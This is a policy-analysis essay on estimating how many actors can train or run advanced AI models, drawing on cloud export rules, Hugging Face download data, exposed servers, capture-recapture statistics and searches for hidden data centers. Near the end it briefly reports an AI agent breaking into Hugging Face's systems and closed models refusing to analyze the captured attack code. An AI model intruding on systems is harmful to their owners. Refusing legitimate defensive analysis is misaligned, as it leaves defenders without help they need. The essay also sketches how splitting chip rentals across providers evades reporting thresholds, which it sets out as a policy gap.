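About 18% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, is outside the United States and China. That puts a ceiling on the November count of about 4,700 customers with 760 chips each. The number of licence applications will be far lower, since most customers in those places don't come from restricted countries. The applications may also understate demand. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using third countries to get around the chip restrictions. If it succeeds, providers will turn such customers away, and the government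 will receive few applications from which to count them.

The threshold could still change. BIS issued the rule without consulting the public first and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### One customer with three providers

Suppose that a company from a restricted country rents H100s from three unrelated providers in three countries.

| Provider | H100s rented | TPP | Above 12 million? |
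|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 11.1 million | No |
| B | 600 | 9.5 million | No |
| C | 500 | 7.9 million | No |
| All three together | 1,800 | 28.4 million | Yes |

None of the providers needs a licence because of this customer, so none has to tell BIS about it. Yet the customer controls more than twice the threshold. If it spread one training run over the three sites and utilization fell from 40% to 25%, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about eight and a half months, compared with almost 14 months on provider A's chips alone. It could also avoid splitting a run by training with one provider and running finished models with the others. The provision on linked data centers might apply if the customer connected the three sites itself, but each provider would have to know about the other two.

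Every reporting threshold has this weakness if each provider applies it only to its own records. If all three providers were American companies or resellers of American services, the 2024 proposal would at least have required them to verify the customer's identity. But each would have seen only its own part of the training run.

Pooling the records would show that there is one customer, with a total of 1,800 chips. Suppose the three providers have 400, 300 and 200 large foreign customers. Without comparing names, an analyst can say only that the number of different customers is between 400 and 900. It is 400 if everyone on the two shorter lists is also on the longest, and 900 if no customer is on more than one list.

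To pool their records, the providers must describe the same customer in the same way. A company might sign one contract under its own name and two through subsidiaries, so the records should be matched by ultimate parent company, the unit that BIS already uses. The pooled record could also be checked for completeness. If a provider owns 50,000 chips, reports renting out 30,000 and uses 10,000 itself, it should be able to explain the other 10,000. They may be idle, under repair, or rented to customers who are missing from the record.

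### Privacy, cost and foreign clouds

The privacy objection is strongest against the 2024 proposal. A foreign journalist who rented one small server would have had to hand over a home address and payment details, and the provider would have logged the time and place of every login. The proposal called for encrypting the records and limiting access to staff who needed them. But it required providers to keep the records for at least two years and did not require them to delete the records afterwards.

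Most of this information is unnecessary for counting actors who can train large models. A rule that applied only to customers renting at least 100 AI chips, for example, would exempt almost all customers. It would also miss actors who run or fine-tune models on a dozen chips, who are probably the larger group. I think this tradeoff is acceptable, because people who need so few chips can easily buy them or rent them elsewhere, so even a strict rule would produce a poor count of them.

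Pooling records could also expose commercial secrets. A company's chip-hours can reveal when it is training its next model and roughly how large that model will be, so a central file would attract competitors and foreign spies. To limit this risk, providers could send a trusted body only a coded identifier for each parent company and the number of chips it rents. That body would add up each company's chips across providers and ask for a name only when the total crossed the threshold. The U.S. Department of Commerce defined privacy-preserving data sharing in its proposal, so it had at least considered such methods.

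The cost of identity checks matters most for small accounts. Checking the documents of someone who spends $10 a month could easily cost more than the provider earns from the account. For a customer renting 3,200 H100s, the cost is trivial, and the provider has probably examined the customer's finances already. The 2024 proposal let providers fit their procedures to their size and risks, but requiring checks only above a minimum rental size would have addressed the cost concern better.

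Customers might also move to cloud providers with weaker checks. Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign company with its own Nvidia chips could have offered the same service with no checks. But five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so customers who needed tens of thousands of chips would have had few other providers to choose from. The November rule is harder to avoid by changing provider, because it applies wherever the chips are. Customers could still avoid it by using clouds that run on Chinese chips. Huawei's small share of the market limits that option for now, but strict American rules give customers a reason to use its chips, which would increase that share.

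### Who is missing from cloud records

Domestic customers are the largest omission. The 2024 proposal exempted U.S. persons, a term that covers foreign branches of American companies as well as anyone located in the United States. The November rule concerns chips that go abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data center. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and no federal rule described here would require counting the customers who use it.

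Ownership tests miss some foreign customers too. A company with many small shareholders may have no one who owns 25%, so the provider has to judge who has substantial control. Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, can hide a parent company from a provider that checks only the documents it receives. They can make one actor look like several, or a restricted company look like an unrestricted one.

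Chains of resellers can make the count of users too low or too high. If a reseller's customer resells the service again, the original provider may know only the first reseller, and a hundred users then appear as one account. The count is too high when one user buys from three resellers and appears as three. The 2024 proposal excluded foreign providers with no American owner unless they resold an American service, and the November rule covers only their customers from restricted countries. A large developer from India or Brazil could rent from a cloud company in the Gulf, and neither rule would require anyone to report it.

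Cloud records also leave out everyone who uses their own chips, from Google to a person with a gaming card at home. Google's absence hardly matters, since it is on every other list. Missing a trading firm or military laboratory with its own cluster is more serious, because sales records may be the only evidence that it has the chips.

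## Open-weight downloads and other traces of use

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own chips does not appear in any registry or cloud company's records. The main trace they leave is a request to the website that hosts the model, usually Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's download figures are the best public data on how open models spread, but they count requests, not people, and one person can make thousands of requests or none.

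Download figures also leave out actors who could use a model but have not downloaded it. If the count gives actors a week to become able, it should include anyone who has suitable chips and could download the weights tomorrow. Download figures are better evidence of how many actors already hold a model, and what those actors can do with it depends mostly on their hardware.

### What Hugging Face counts

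A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, and a large model's weights may fill dozens of them. To avoid counting one model dozens of times, Hugging Face counts only requests for certain "query files", according to its *Models Download Stats*. The default query file is config.json, a short file that describes the model's architecture. Every request for it adds one download, including a "HEAD" request, which asks for information about a file without fetching it. A program that only checks whether its copy is up to date can therefore add to the count without downloading any weights.

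The same rule misses some real downloads. According to a forum answer in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, someone who fetches only the weights and never requests a query file adds nothing to the count. But each file in GGUF, a format popular for running models on home computers, counts separately, so a person who copies a repository with ten compressed versions of one model adds ten downloads.

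Hugging Face counts all the dataset files that one IP address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*, but it describes no such rule for models. Users in another forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, noticed all-time model download counts falling from one day to the next and could not establish whether this was a correction or a fault.

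### Two datasets of downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal logs to count weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, with at most one download counted per user per day. It excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models account for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

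Automatic tests also inflate the download counts of old models. Software developers often write tests that load a small model, and the tests keep running for years after anyone has a use for the model itself. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloaded a small 2022 model from Meta whenever its developers tested a change. For many of their results, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

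*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covered far fewer models in more detail. It tracked about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT and left out image generators and models that only classify or index text. Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand monthly download figures for the leading developers from November 2023 to July 2025, and they removed unexplained spikes from this data. Since July 2025 their own program has recorded every public model's download total once a day. They don't remove repeat downloads, because the public totals don't show who made each request. By March 2026 they had counted 2.04 billion downloads, six times as many as a year earlier.

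Both studies found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones, but they disagree widely about China's share.

| Source | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, August 2024 to August 2025 | One download per user per day, new models only | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face, year to March 2026 | Downloads of all models | 41% | Not given |
| Lambert and Brand, total to March 2026 | All downloads of about 1,500 language models | 56% | 35% |

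The 41% figure comes from Hugging Face's spring report on open models (2026). Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies treat people who repackage models. Longpre and colleagues attribute 34% of recent downloads to developers with no known affiliation and 24% to international or online groups. Many of these people compress or adapt a model that a large company trained. LM Studio's community account, which repackages models for a program that runs them on home computers, alone received 16.4% of recent downloads. Lambert and Brand track the original models, so nearly every download in their data is attributed to a company with a known headquarters.

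None of these shares shows which countries the downloaders are in. For example, a student in Brazil who downloads Alibaba's Qwen adds to China's share. The figures are useful for studying the influence of Chinese and American developers, but they can't be used to count the actors in each country who hold or run open models.

### Most downloads are of small models

Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, according to the company's summer report, as summarized in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). By the end of November there were more than 3 million, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the company's autumn report. Most are rarely used. In August, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

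Even these basic figures depend on the counting method. If 85.6% of 2.96 million models had fewer than 200 downloads, about 426,000 had at least that many. Yet Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 such models a year earlier, using a stricter method. Hugging Face's spring report also attributes 49.6% of downloads to the 200 most-downloaded models, which appears to be a misreading. In the original study, that share belongs to the 2,875 models that were among the top 200 in at least one week. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models in July 2026 and found that the top 100 had 53.4% of that group's downloads.

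The most popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them. It can't hold a conversation, and no one would count its users as dangerous actors. Its repository recorded 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, about 70% as many as Longpre and colleagues counted for all 851,000 models over five years.

Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. The next table shows the most-downloaded model in five of their size classes as of May 2026. The memory column assumes half a byte per parameter.

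| Size class (parameters) | Most-downloaded model | Downloads | Memory for the weights | Enough hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | 0.3 GB | A phone |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152 million | 4 GB | A good laptop |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68 million | 10 GB | A gaming card |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 38 million | 60 GB | One H100 |
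| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 million | 336 GB | Five H100s |

A count of capable actors can exclude everything in the first two rows. Deciding which of the remaining models to count is harder, because the best models that run on a gaming card now rival much larger ones on some benchmarks. Researchers should therefore select models by tested capability, regardless of size, and add up the downloads of those that pass.

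Large models such as DeepSeek-R1 rank much higher when repeat downloads are left out, according to AI World, a site that analyzes Hugging Face data. DeepSeek-R1 was the most-downloaded recent model in the data of Longpre and colleagues, with 2.8% of the total. A minority of users has moved to very large models, but the typical download is still tiny. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

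The download count for a large model also depends on how well known it is. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open models, recorded 410,100 downloads of GLM-5.3 shortly after its release in September 2026, and 1,200 of K2-Horizon, a 375-billion-parameter model released the same day. K2-Horizon is half the size of GLM-5.2, so many actors have the hardware to run it, but most of them had not downloaded it.

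### Why downloads both overcount and undercount

Suppose five actors download the same model from Hugging Face in one month. A software company runs an automatic test that starts 200 fresh machines a day, and each requests the model. Another company downloads it once and puts it on an internal server for 500 employees. A cloud provider stores one copy, which 300 customers load onto machines they rent. A student copies it to a disk and shares it with 20 friends. The owner of a mirror site, which offers copies of other sites' files, downloads it once and passes it on to 2,000 unconnected people.

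| Downloader | Public download count | One per user per day | Actors who now hold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with automatic tests | 6,000 | 30 | 1 |
| Company with an internal server | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cloud provider | 1 | 1 | 301 |
| Student with a disk | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Mirror site | 1 | 1 | 2,001 |
| Total | 6,004 | 34 | 2,325 |

The 500 employees count as one actor because they have one chain of command. The public count is 2.6 times too high, and the stricter count is almost 70 times too low. Without the mirror site, the public count would be nearly 19 times too high. No single correction factor will convert downloads into actors, because the factor depends on the number of automatic systems and hidden copies, and Hugging Face can't see the copies.

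Automatic requests are becoming more common. Coding agents now fetch models from Hugging Face directly, and one agent, Claude Code, made 67.8% of all such requests in April 2026, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. Swings that large reflect how a few programs work more than how many people use them.

Lambert and Brand acknowledge both kinds of error but argue that downloads show the same general trends as other measures. That is a good reason to use downloads to compare Qwen with Llama, since the errors affect both. It doesn't justify using them to count people, which requires the absolute number to be right as well as the trend.

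Hugging Face, which had 13 million users in 2025, could publish a better count by reporting how many different users downloaded the full weights of each large model in a year. Longpre and colleagues have already used its logs to remove repeat downloads by the same user. This count would still miss hidden copies, but it would remove most of the overcount. Some developers also "gate" their models, which means that users must accept conditions or share their details before downloading, and this gives the developer a list of names. But gated models account for only about 3.6% of downloads, and the LLaMA leak of 2023 showed how quickly copies can reach people who aren't on the list.

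### Published fine-tuned models

A person who publishes a fine-tuned model has shown that they can modify one, which is much stronger evidence than a download. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, so researchers can count the derivatives of each original. Constellation Research, quoting the summer report, reports 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. By the end of November, Qwen had more than 170,000.

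Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, according to Rai (2026), *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap.

Many derivatives involve no training. The summer report counted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the GGUF format, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54. Converting a model takes a standard program and some time. If the 151,448 derivatives include all these conversions, about 123,000 others remain. Lambert and Brand leave out such conversions and any derivative with five or fewer downloads, but spam still distorted their figures for June 2024.

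The next step is to estimate how many people published the remaining derivatives. If the average account published two of them, 123,000 derivatives would come from about 61,000 accounts, and if it published ten, from about 12,000. These averages are illustrative, but a researcher could calculate the real one, because every public repository's address includes the account name. Automation will make the number of people harder to estimate, because one person with an AI agent could publish hundreds of variants. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds on Hugging Face.

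The count must also specify a level of capability. Someone who has fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on a laptop hasn't shown that they could fine-tune a model a thousand times larger. The largest derivatives come from organizations with substantial hardware. The AI Wire reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 started from Chinese models, so the publishers of those derivatives can modify a model at that scale.

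A count of published derivatives leaves out everyone who keeps their work private. A bank that fine-tunes a model on customer records won't upload the result, and neither will most criminals. The number of accounts that have published a derivative of a capable model, adjusted for people with several accounts, is therefore roughly a lower bound on the number of actors able to modify one.

### Other hosting sites, exposed servers and routed traffic

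Hugging Face's figures leave out downloads from other sites, the most important of which in China is Alibaba's ModelScope. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a reprint of a China Daily article, puts Qwen's downloads on Hugging Face at about 2.045 billion in 2026 and its total across all platforms at over 3 billion. The difference of almost a billion, about a third of the total, may not all come from other sites, because sources disagree about the period the total covers. China Daily calls it cumulative, whereas Rai writes that it covers only the past six months. If it is cumulative, the difference also includes Qwen's downloads from Hugging Face before 2026, which leaves much less for ModelScope.

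Internet scans can find models that are running. Many people run open models with Ollama, a free program that by default answers requests only from the same computer. If the owner opens it to the internet without a password, anyone can find it by scanning and see which models it holds. In September 2025 the security group Cisco Talos reported in *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* that it had found about 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, and that about a fifth of them had models ready to answer. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

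The second figure is about 160 times the first, mostly because the search methods differed. Cisco Talos made a quick search of an existing index of internet devices, while SentinelOne and Censys collected sightings over 293 days. A home connection whose internet address changes every week could appear as 40 hosts in that time. About 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the sightings, which is a safer estimate of the servers that stay online. Both studies counted only servers exposed by configuration mistakes, so they missed every properly protected one, and most of the hosts they found probably run small models. Still, these scans are the only source here that detects self-hosted models in operation. If a survey found that one Ollama user in a hundred exposes their server, the 23,000 hosts would imply about 2.3 million users.

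Traffic through routing services is another trace of use. OpenRouter, the best known of these services, passes each customer's request to a company that hosts the chosen model. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of tokens among OpenRouter's monthly top ten open models rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, reached 27.2% of these tokens within about a month of its release in December 2025. Its downloads did not rise comparably, because a few hosting companies had downloaded the model and served it to everyone else.

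This traffic is a poor basis for a count of actors. Tokens measure the volume of work, and one customer running busy agents can use more of them than thousands of casual customers. The customers also don't hold the weights, so they resemble customers of a closed model, and only the hosting companies are able actors. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it because the service has a limited range of users and models and attracts people to models that are hard to get elsewhere. In *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, 龙 reports that Vercel, a company that hosts websites and also routes AI requests, handled nearly a third of its AI requests with open models in June 2026. That share shows how common open models have become in business, but it doesn't measure the number of users either.

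### Accounts with closed models

Developers of closed models know much more about their users than Hugging Face does about its own. Each request comes from an account with an email address and often a payment method, and the developer can read the request itself. OpenAI or Anthropic could report how many accounts asked for help with a cyberattack last month. Such customers are not able actors, but the numbers would help estimate how many people want to misuse a model.

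Fraudulent, resold and stolen accounts make these records less reliable for counting actors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models. If the accusation is right, counting accounts would have overstated the number of actors by a factor of about 8,000. Resellers cause the opposite error, as they do in cloud records, because a hundred attackers can look like one busy customer. The British finding that attackers in autumn 2026 bought closed-model access from illegal resellers suggests that this error is largest among the users who matter most. When someone uses a stolen account, the developer's records attribute the use to the account's owner.

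### Who could run the strongest open models

Large open models matter because they trail closed ones by only about four months in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). To run one at a useful speed, an actor needs enough fast memory to hold all its weights:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter.

At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) takes up about 377 gigabytes and Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) about 1,400. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so GLM-5.2 needs at least five H100s and Kimi K3 at least 18. Running either model also takes working memory for each task, so one standard server with eight H100s is more realistic for GLM-5.2 and three such servers for Kimi K3. At the H100's launch price of about $34,000, the chips alone would cost about $270,000 for GLM-5.2 and $820,000 for Kimi K3.

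DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It still needs memory for all of them, but it can run slowly from the ordinary memory of a large workstation, which is much cheaper. The free program llama.cpp does this, and people have published versions of models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters for it. The computer must read the active parameters from memory for each new token, so at half a byte each, with memory that delivers 200 gigabytes a second, the speed is at most

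200 ÷ (37 × 0.5) ≈ 11 tokens per second.

That is fast enough for a conversation, but AISI's simulated network attacks used up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which would take over three months at this speed. The real time would be shorter because much of an agent's work is reading, which models do faster than writing, but a workstation would still be poorly suited to long attacks.

The world has too few AI chips for most downloads of DeepSeek-R1 to have led to a continuously running copy. The model had 24.8 million downloads by May 2026. Roughly 20 million AI chips had shipped by the end of 2025, enough to run 4 million copies at once at five chips per copy. Some newer chips have more than twice the memory of an H100, but even at two chips per copy the limit would be 10 million. Most of these chips were also busy with other work, so the great majority of the downloads must have been repeat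 requests, brief trials, or copies that sat on a disk or ran slowly on ordinary computers.

The supply of chips also limits the number of owners. The 4.8 million H100-equivalents outside the hyperscalers and China are enough for at most 600,000 owners with eight each, and the real number must be much smaller. Hugging Face is one organization that can run GLM-5.2. After an AI agent broke into its systems in 2026, closed models refused to analyze the captured attack code, so its staff used a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines.

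Far more people can rent the hardware to run GLM-5.2 than already own it. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a server with eight H100s costs $24 an hour, which most people who know how to set up a model on it can afford. The number of actors able to run GLM-5.2 therefore depends mainly on how many people have that skill and can find a provider willing to rent them a server.

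## Estimating the actors that no list shows

No source of evidence on able actors is complete, and each one errs in its own way.

| Source | Unit counted | Actors it can show | Delay | Main error | Resulting count of able actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model databases | Models | Those who have trained | Days to months after release | Secret models, undisclosed compute | Too low |
| Registries | Models, developers or services | Mostly those who have trained | Two weeks under EU law, but no public list yet | Models kept in-house or never sold in the country | Too low |
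| Chip tracking | Chips | Owners able to train | Three to four months | Many chips do other work, and renters are invisible | Too high for owners, blind to renters |
| Cloud checks | Customers | Renters able to train | No public count yet | Domestic customers and split rentals | Too low |
| Download data | Requests | Those who modify or run | A day to a month | Repeat requests, partly offset by hidden copies | Usually too high |

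China's filings are the exception among registries, because they overstate the number of actors with dangerous models.

When two sources list actors by name, the overlap between the lists gives a clue to how many actors are missing from both. The rows can't be added up to get a total, because they count different things (models, chips, customers and requests).

### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count animals, such as the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

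Let n1 be the number of names on one list, n2 the number on another, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the reasoning: the first list should cover about the same share of the second list as it does of the whole population. So

m / n2 ≈ n1 / N, which gives N ≈ n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose one list has 40 AI developers, another has 30, and 20 developers are on both. The first list includes two thirds of the developers on the second, so it presumably includes two thirds of all developers, and the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The lists name 50 different developers between them, which leaves an estimated 10 on neither. Chance alone makes the total uncertain by about 10 in either direction.

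The formula needs four assumptions:

- The population is closed, meaning that nobody enters or leaves it between the dates of the two lists. If some developers close and others start up, fewer names match and the estimate is too high.
- Analysts match names correctly. If 5 of the 20 shared developers use a subsidiary's name on one list and nobody notices, m falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 80.
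- The lists are independent, so being on one doesn't change a developer's chance of being on the other. If press coverage leads to both a database entry and a letter from a regulator, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.
- Every developer has the same chance of being listed. Suppose there are 100 developers, and each list includes 90% of the 30 famous ones but only 10% of the 70 obscure ones. Each list then has about 34 names, about 25 names are on both, and the estimate is 46.

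The most important failure for AI is that some actors may have no chance of being on any list. Suppose another 60 developers, such as military laboratories and trading firms with their own clusters, can't appear on either list. The lists still have 40 and 30 names with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60, but the true number is 120.

An analyst could not detect the mistake from the three numbers. Half of the developers on the first list are also on the second, but with 120 developers in total, only 10 of the 80 missing from the first list are on the second. The lists are strongly dependent, but an analyst can't measure that dependence without knowing how many developers are on neither. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every such estimate needs an assumption that the data cannot test,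 and that models that fit the same lists equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. They advise against producing an estimate if nobody can justify an assumption for a particular set of lists.

### The British estimate of modern slavery

In 2014 the UK Home Office published an estimate of the number of modern slavery victims, using multiple systems estimation, a version of capture-recapture for more than two lists. Bales, Hesketh and Silverman (2015) describe the method in *Modern slavery in the UK*. They began with 2,744 potential victims whom the National Crime Agency had identified in 2013. They grouped reports from over 100 organizations into six lists: local authorities, charities, police forces, the agency itself, other government bodies and the general public. Of the 2,744 people, 2,492 were on only one list.

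Six lists allow 64 combinations of presence and absence, and the only one that nobody can observe is absence from all six. Bales and colleagues fitted a model in which the expected number of people on a given combination of lists, λ, satisfies

log λ = μ + (a term α for each list) + (a term β for some pairs of lists).

The β terms allow for dependence between lists. For example, a victim known to a local authority was more likely to be known also to the police. For people on no list, all the α and β terms disappear, so the expected number is e^μ. In a version that merged the police and the agency into one list, μ was 9.06, which implies about 8,600 unknown victims. Bales and colleagues estimated 10,000 to 13,000 victims including the known ones, so the authorities knew of roughly 20 to 30%. They called these conclusions tentative because nobody could easily verify the assumptions.

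Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues made the main criticism in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2019). Bales and colleagues had used the data to decide which β terms to include, then calculated the range as if they had chosen the model in advance. Whitehead and colleagues simulated 10,000 sets of lists with a known number of hidden victims and applied the same procedure to each. The resulting 95% ranges contained the true number only 39.1% of the time. Including every pair of lists in the original analysis barely changed the estimated total but widened its range to 6,155–20,761.

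The model also had no terms for dependence among three lists beyond what the pairs explain. When Whitehead and colleagues included such terms and removed the unhelpful ones, another standard procedure, they estimated a total of 5,552, with a range of 4,407 to 7,485 that doesn't overlap with the Home Office's. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for this purpose and suggested tracking the number of known victims over time instead.

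Silverman later acknowledged in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers. Vincent, Bales and colleagues, who support the method, responded to the critics in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020). Even if the original figure was about right, its narrow range gave policymakers too much confidence in it.

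No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture to AI developers. The closest is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which estimates how many actions by AI agents are missing from computer logs.

Researchers could start by comparing Epoch AI's database with the EU's list of models with systemic risk, if the European Commission publishes one. Developers that sell a prominent model worldwide would probably be on both, and a secretive laboratory would be on neither. The result would therefore be a better lower limit than either list alone, but a poor estimate of the total. It would also be unstable because the lists would be short. If Epoch AI listed 13 developers and the Commission listed 10, a change in the overlap from 8 to 6 would raise the estimate from 16 to 22.

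### Hardware ceilings and expert judgment

The supply of chips limits how many hidden owners there can be. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI traced all but 4.5 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a named company. They think more work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

If those million chips are as powerful as H100s, at most about 310 unknown owners could each have the 3,200 needed for a 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP. At most about 30 could each have enough for a 10^26 FLOP run of the same length. If 5% of chips are still untraced at the end of 2026, when the world may have 50 million H100-equivalents, these limits rise to about 780 and 80.

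These limits don't apply to renters, who can take turns on the same chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $21 million. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's capacity includes rented foreign chips along with legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production. The total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range would be enough for 560 to 1,500 simultaneous runs of 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't measure how many organizations could carry them out.

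Structured expert judgment can help with quantities nobody has measured. To estimate the number of capable actors, researchers could follow the procedure Murray and colleagues used for ransomware. They could ask recruiters how many teams could manage a large training run, and ask cloud sales staff how many customers could get 3,200 chips within six months. Adding a few questions with known answers would show which experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

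Experts may be least reliable on the quantities we most need them to estimate, since those in the ransomware study disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers. Whitehead and colleagues also warn that if analysts start out certain of something, no later data can change their result. For example, a panel that ruled out secret military models at the outset would still estimate that there were none, even if evidence of them later appeared.

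### Searching for undeclared sites

A government can also look for hidden data centers directly. Epoch AI does this with news reports, building permits and satellite images. Its public map covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, at 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. The rest includes smaller data centers. Epoch AI told 404 Media that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

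Large sites are the easiest to spot by satellite because their cooling equipment is conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts, needs large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. An automated classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed four known smaller ones.

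A site with 3,200 H100s draws about 5 megawatts including cooling, so satellites could easily miss a single-site training run of 10^25 FLOP. A 10^26 FLOP run completed in 90 days would draw about 50 megawatts and be much harder to hide. The 10-megawatt limit becomes less useful each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so after three years a site drawing the same power could do about four times as much computing.

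Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. That load rules out an ordinary house and leaves about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States. Most businesses use far less power at night, but a training run continues around the clock. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had such a steady load. If that share held for all of the roughly 492,000 American buildings of this size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check, though a national computer model of buildings suggests fewer than ten.

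Utilities already find loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at up to 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much power as 16 H100s. The utility BC Hydro compared the electricity entering each neighbourhood with the total on customers' meters, and eventually reduced the theft by over 80%. This method only detects power that bypasses the meter, so to find an AI developer that pays its bills, a utility would have to look for unusually steady use instead.

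A developer could also hide its chips behind the meter of a factory or large office. Parshall assumes that a host would need to use at least five times as much power as the chips. A government couldn't identify such a site directly from meter readings, so it would have to inspect a sample of possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take about as many visits as American workplace safety inspectors make, around 30,000 a year. That is feasible under a treaty that restricts AI training, but hard to justify just to improve a count.

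Purchases and hiring leave traces too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using records from suppliers of specialized data center equipment, since a developer that smuggles chips may still buy other equipment openly. A government could also look for AI engineers who move together to an employer with no known AI product. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include monitoring where AI researchers work. This gap matters because a developer that rents a cluster has no building of its own to find but still needs skilled people for a large training run.

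### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq's nuclear program shows why checking declared sites is not enough. In the 1980s, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors verified the nuclear materials and facilities that states declared. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, they had access to four locations in a complex of hundreds of buildings, according to PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*. Iraq carried out much of its secret weapons work in other buildings at the same site. The program went undetected for a decade, according to the IAEA official Jacques Baute (*Timeline IRAQ*, 2004). After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found thirty sites with nuclear activities, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Iraq had declared nuclear material only at Tuwaitha.

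An audit of declared AI models could miss an undeclared developer, just as inspectors could have confirmed everything Iraq declared and still missed its weapons program.

The ceasefire terms gave inspectors much wider access, though Iraq continued to hide equipment and move it between sites. Unannounced visits made concealment harder. Inspectors wiped surfaces to test for traces of nuclear material, studied what Iraq had bought in the 1980s, and used information from other governments. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which states can accept in addition to ordinary inspections. It requires them to provide more information and gives inspectors access to more places.

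Some of these changes would transfer well to AI, especially checking purchase records, interviewing staff and visiting undeclared buildings. Particle sampling has no obvious equivalent, because training a model leaves no physical residue.

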